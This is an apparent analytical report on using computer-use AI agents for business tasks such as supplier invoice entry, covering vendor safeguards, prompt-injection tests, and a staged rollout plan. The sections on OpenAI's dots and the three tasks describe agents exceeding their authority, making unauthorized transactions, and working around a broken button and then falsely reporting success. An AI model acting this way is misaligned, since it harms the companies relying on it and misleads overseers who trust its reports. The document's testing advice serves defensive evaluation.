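| Feature | Preview | General availability |
|---|---|---|
| Regions | United States only | All commercial regions |
| Models | OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Models from OpenAI and Anthropic |
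| Passwords | Encrypted storage or a key vault | The same |
| Audit records | Session replay, with logs sent to Microsoft's compliance service | Run history, with logs sent to the same service |
| Data-loss policies | Administrators can switch the tool on or off | Included |
| Human review | Emails to a reviewer when the model asks for help | Checkpoints for low-confidence steps, exceptions and approvals |

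Most of these features weren't new. Microsoft's *What's new in Copilot Studio* dates the stored passwords and session replay to January, when the tool was still in preview.

The audit records are useful only if the customer keeps the right ones. Microsoft lets customers store logs for as little as seven days or as long as they like, with or without screenshots. The manufacturer would need the screenshots to investigate a suspicious entry.

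Seethi and Nguyen (2026) write in *Supercharge Your Agents with Computer Use in Copilot Studio* that the data-loss policies let an administrator enable or disable the computer-use tool across the company. This switch doesn't control what data the agent enters once it is running.

Parts of the product stayed in preview. In June, Microsoft's *Configure where computer use runs* still carried the notice against production use for two of the three kinds of machine, the hosted browser and the pool of cloud PCs, but not for machines that customers supplied themselves. A company could therefore run the finished tool on a preview machine without noticing. That may have changed by November, when Hale (2026) reported on cloud PCs for agents in *Microsoft is giving agents their own Cloud PC capabilities*. According to Microsoft's *Where do I govern my Copilot Studio agents?*, some agents can also have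 their own Microsoft 365 accounts with limited permissions. This helps with email and shared files but doesn't limit what an agent can do in someone else's finance system.

### Support for a product is not evidence about a task

Microsoft now backs the tool's availability with service-level agreements, but those don't cover whether the agent enters the right amount.

Microsoft product managers Seethi and Nguyen drew this distinction in slides three weeks before the release. They recommend scripted automation for companies "needing production now" in mission-critical systems. They recommend computer use where the screens change often and "misclicks" or retries are acceptable, and their example is work that only reads data. But they also suggest having the agent create sales orders and post a day's transactions to an accounting program. A misclick in either job changes a company's records,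 so a customer who followed these suggestions could be going against the slides' own advice.

### What the Graebel story measures

Microsoft's main example of live use is Graebel, a relocation firm whose agent enters service orders from emails. In March, Microsoft's *Graebel drives growth and automation through AI innovation* (2026) described "extremely strong performance" in early tests and a plan to move the agent into production once human-in-the-loop controls became available. By May 13, Lazrek described the agent as live and "processing real volume". Microsoft's undated *Graebel uses governed automation to modernize global relocation service orders* calls the project a pilot that covers a small set of common order types and aims to eventually cover more than 30 service categories.

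These accounts are compatible if Graebel is running a pilot on real orders. They show that a company was willing to let an agent write to a live system and wanted people to handle the doubtful cases first. They also describe a sensible choice of task, since the system had no suitable API and earlier scripted automation had been too rigid.

The accounts don't show how well the agent works, because Microsoft doesn't report how many orders the agent handled, passed to people or got wrong. The same accounts could describe an agent that passed half its orders to people or one that passed 2%. Microsoft also has an interest in publishing successes.

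The only success rate in these accounts is for software that isn't a computer-use agent. Graebel used to have 16 people handling hundreds of emailed invoices a day. Since early 2022 it has automated much of that work with software that extracts the data from each invoice and creates the record directly in its finance system, without clicking through screens. Microsoft puts the success rate at close to three-quarters, depending on the quality of the documents. So after four years, on a job very like the manufacturer's, people still handle more than a quarter of the work. Messy invoices are hard to read even when the data is easy to enter, and software that is better at clicking through screens won't solve that problem.

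Savings figures in other customer stories need similar care. According to Directions on Microsoft (2026), an independent analyst firm, Copilot Studio's tool for estimating savings relies on amounts that the agent's builder enters for each task. The tool multiplies this assumed amount by the number of runs and doesn't measure how long the work would have taken without the agent.

### Agents sold for real accounts

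While developers were being advised to isolate their agents, consumers were getting agents designed for their real accounts. OpenAI launched agents called dots in September 2026. Each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, uses the tools its owner connects, and keeps working on recurring jobs without a new request each time. Fortune reported in December that dots had become available to subscribers paying $20 a month, could send email and make purchases, and competed with Meta's Muse.

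OpenAI tested dots against the kinds of attacks that an always-on agent would face. In each of 100 simulated runs, a dot received 500 emails, including 166 attacks, some of which tried to divert payments. None succeeded. All 2,638 attempts in which an attacking program rewrote a single email in response to the dot's behavior also failed.

That is a strong result, but it doesn't prove the model is immune. Emails within one run aren't independent, so it is more cautious to count by run, and zero failures in 100 runs is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3% of runs. The attacker was also a version of GPT-Red, which OpenAI had used to train the model.

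Human testers found weaknesses in how dots handled sensitive disclosures and in when dots asked for confirmation. OpenAI tightened the confirmation rules, which fixed the problems in the cases it retested. It launched with some known vulnerabilities still open, judging that acceptable "given the conditions required to exploit them". The attacks usually needed a lot of preparation and either a very permissive user or advanced techniques across several applications, and were often hard to repeat.

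Dots also tended to exceed their instructions more often as their work accumulated. In one test, OpenAI gave each dot a first task, a series of related tasks and then a final one, and changed the limits of its authority along the way. The dot overstepped in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between, and in 19.7% with ten. These were moderate violations, such as carrying information from one task into another, and OpenAI found no severe ones. For the manufacturer, carrying information between tasks could mean showing one supplier another's prices. Starting a fresh session for each supplier would be safer than letting one session run all morning.

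### Why do developers get more warnings?

The contrast with dots is a way to test three explanations for the warnings to developers.

Vendors' contracts already shift liability to users, so that is probably not the main purpose of the warnings. OpenAI's terms, for example, make users responsible for what dots do and for any payments dots make, but contain no warning to keep dots away from real accounts. If OpenAI needed such a warning to protect itself, it would have the most reason to attach one to a product that spends consumers' money.

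Many of the warnings also give more detail than legal protection requires. Microsoft discloses that its tool succeeds on about 35% of desktop tasks and has trouble with date pickers. These details help customers but could hurt sales. Liability better explains the broadest exclusions, such as Microsoft's exclusion of all financial transactions, which would help the company in a dispute with a customer whose agent had paid the wrong supplier.

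The evidence that a real risk remains is stronger because it comes from the vendors' own tests. Attackers could still break one of Anthropic's screen-control scenarios with Opus 5, and OpenAI's most careful model still made unauthorized transactions in tests designed to provoke them. But this risk alone can't explain the contrast, since dots run on the same OpenAI model.

The difference in safeguards explains more of it. OpenAI supplies a dot's computer, a confirmation policy written for proactive work, a second model that reviews certain actions and a system that monitors for misbehavior. With these rules, the rate of severe misbehavior was 0.84% in a harder version of OpenAI's workplace tests. A developer who buys access to the model has to build the driver, the sandbox and the approval step, and can get any of them wrong.

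The developer's version does have some protection, however. OpenAI applies its misbehavior monitoring to all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools. Copilot Studio is a finished product with password storage, allow lists and human review, yet Microsoft still excludes payments from its intended uses. Safeguards can't explain that difference between Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies may tolerate different amounts of risk, or they may have different losses in mind. Someone whose agent buys the wrong shoes will probably notice and can return them, while a wrong payment among 200 supplier invoices could go unnoticed for weeks.

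### Advice from outside the vendors

In December 2025, Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology, told security chiefs that they "must block all AI browsers in the foreseeable future" (Alger, 2025, *Should Organizations Block AI Browsers?*). Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* adds that the block should last until companies can manage the risks adequately.

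Gartner's reasons included prompt injection, mistaken actions, stolen passwords and expensive wrong purchases. It also worried that employees would have the browser complete their security training. More generally, it complained that the browsers' default settings put convenience ahead of security.

That advice concerned browsers that employees use for everyday work. Thurrott's *Gartner* describes one defining feature as a sidebar that summarizes and interacts with the open tab. An invoice agent that runs on its own machine, can visit only two approved sites, and uses an account that can't make payments avoids several of the problems Gartner named, though a malicious PDF could still reach it.

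Security Boulevard's *Gartner's AI Browser Ban* (2025) called the advice to block AI browsers futile because similar agents were already inside office software such as Microsoft 365, Slack and Zoom. A company could block every AI browser and still have agents reading its email. But that is a reason to control those agents as well, and it doesn't justify allowing AI browsers.

Gartner doesn't appear to have revised its recommendation since, although the best models became much harder to attack in 2026. David C's analysis for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, from the same month, has held up better because its rule about limiting a model's privileges doesn't depend on how good the models are. A company can apply that rule to the invoice agent today.

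### A readiness test

The evidence in the earlier sections suggests six questions to ask about a task before giving it to an agent:

1. **Is there a programming interface that can do the job?** If so, the company should normally use it.
2. **Can the company undo the action, and for how long?** A draft is easy to delete until someone releases it.
3. **Who can put content in front of the agent?** Suppliers, customers and the public all count as outsiders, including on approved sites.
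4. **What could the agent reveal?** This covers everything visible on its screen, not just the fields it needs.
5. **How often does it get this task wrong?** The company has to measure this on its own material, counting wrong entries separately from requests for help.
6. **Would someone notice an error before it did any harm?** A check after the payment goes out doesn't count.

The answers affect one another. An agent with a fairly high error rate can be acceptable if people catch its mistakes while they are still cheap to fix. For accidental errors, a simple formula captures this:

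expected loss per item = error rate × share of errors missed × average loss per missed error

Take the manufacturer's 50,000 invoices a year. On the earlier assumptions about clerks' time, typing one in by hand costs $1.50 and checking a draft costs 25 cents. Each draft therefore saves $1.25, before the cost of the agent. Suppose the agent gets 2% of invoices wrong, the clerks catch nine in ten of those, and a missed error costs an average of $200 after the company has recovered what it can. The expected loss is:

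0.02 × 0.1 × $200 = $0.40

The manufacturer saves a net 85 cents per invoice, or $42,500 a year. The real savings would be somewhat higher, since clerks who type by hand also make errors.

Now suppose the agent releases payments and nobody checks them. The manufacturer saves another 25 cents per invoice, or $12,500 a year. But it misses all the errors instead of one in ten, so the expected loss per invoice rises by $3.60, from 40 cents to $4.

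### Three tasks

| Question | Testing the company's own website | Entering invoices as drafts | Releasing payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming interface | No substitute, since the screen is what needs testing | Sometimes available, so check first | Usually available as a payment run |
| Undoing a mistake | Reset the test copy | Delete the draft before release | Often impossible |
| Outside content | None, if staff wrote all the pages | Suppliers' PDFs and portal | Payment details that came from suppliers |
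| Sensitive data | Invented records | Bank details and prices | The same, plus control over money |
| Tolerable error rate | High | A few percent, if clerks catch most errors | About 1 in 700, before counting attacks |
| Noticing errors | A developer repeats the failed step | Clerks and ordinary code compare the values | Often only when a supplier complains |
| Ready? | Yes | After measurement | No |

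Testing a website is close to an ideal first job for an agent. The agent works through a test copy of the company's shop, places a pretend order and reports anything that breaks. A false alarm wastes a few minutes of a developer's time. Missing a fault is more serious. Agents sometimes work around obstacles to finish a task, so one might get past a broken button that would have stopped a customer, then report that the order went through. The company should tell the agent to report every obstacle, and should break a few buttons on purpose to see whether it does.

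The test has to stay on the copy of the shop, because on the live one a test order could reach the warehouse and customer reviews would put outside text on the screen.

The agent can be used to enter drafts if the finance system has no suitable interface, the agent's account can't release or edit anything else, and someone compares each draft with its invoice. The manufacturer should check the first condition carefully. Graebel connects its invoice automation directly to its finance system and uses screen control only for a system without a direct connection. The manufacturer might find that only the supplier portals require screen control. The agent could then download the PDFs, and ordinary software could create the drafts.

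Payments are not ready for live use for several reasons, but the manufacturer can address the accidental errors. At an error rate of 1 in 700, the extra losses would equal the 25 cents saved per payment. A run of about 2,200 payments without a mistake would be good evidence that the agent's error rate is lower than that. At 200 invoices a day, this would take 11 working days.

No trial of that length can show how the agent handles attacks. At the rate assumed earlier, the manufacturer would see about five hostile invoices a year. Even if the agent resisted all five, its true failure rate against such attacks could still be as high as 45%. If the agent could redirect a large supplier's payments, the expected loss would be $50,000 a year, four times what removing the clerk would save. Spending the $5,000 on a model ten times as resistant seems worthwhile at the assumed attack rates, but those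 rates are invented, and the loss would come as a single $2 million theft.

There is also little need for an agent here, because once a person has approved a batch of bills, finance systems can usually pay them without anyone clicking through a screen.

### A staged rollout

The manufacturer can introduce drafting in four stages and move to the next stage only when the results justify it. In the table, a silent error is a wrong entry that the agent made without asking for help. The thresholds are examples for a company with 200 invoices a day.

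| Stage | What the agent does | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test copy | Enters 300 past invoices, including unusual ones, and meets 50 planted attacks | No silent errors in supplier, amount or account number; no successful attacks |
| 2. Read-only | Reads every live invoice for 20 working days while clerks enter them as usual | No more silent errors than the clerks make; no wrong account numbers |
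| 3. Limited drafts | Drafts 1,000 invoices from a few regular suppliers, and clerks check each one | Silent errors in at most five drafts; clerks catch at least 45 of 50 planted errors |
| 4. All drafts | Drafts every invoice, and clerks still check each one | None: the manufacturer stays here and repeats the stage 3 checks every quarter |

The first stage screens out agents that make frequent errors. No errors in 300 invoices would mean the true error rate is probably below 1%, which still allows up to 500 wrong entries a year. This stage also tests the clicking and typing, which the second stage can't. The second stage covers about 4,000 invoices, and no wrong account numbers among those would put the true rate of such errors below roughly 0.08%. It also gives the manufacturer the clerks' own error rate, which it needs for a fair comparison and may never have measured.

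The third stage tests the clerks as well as the agent. If the clerks catch only 30 of the 50 planted errors, the manufacturer would need a clearer approval screen, shorter checking sessions, or code that compares account numbers automatically. A better model won't fix the problem. The manufacturer also has to remove every planted error before the next payment run.

The manufacturer should return the job to the first stage after even one payment to an account that wasn't on file, or any attempt by the agent to edit a supplier's record, and keep it there until someone has found the cause. A new model, a redesigned portal or a change to the agent's permissions should also return the job to the first stage. Vendors released new models every couple of months in 2026, so the manufacturer should keep its 300 test invoices and planted attacks ready to run again. If it can choose when to switch models,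 it should keep the old one until the new one has passed these tests.
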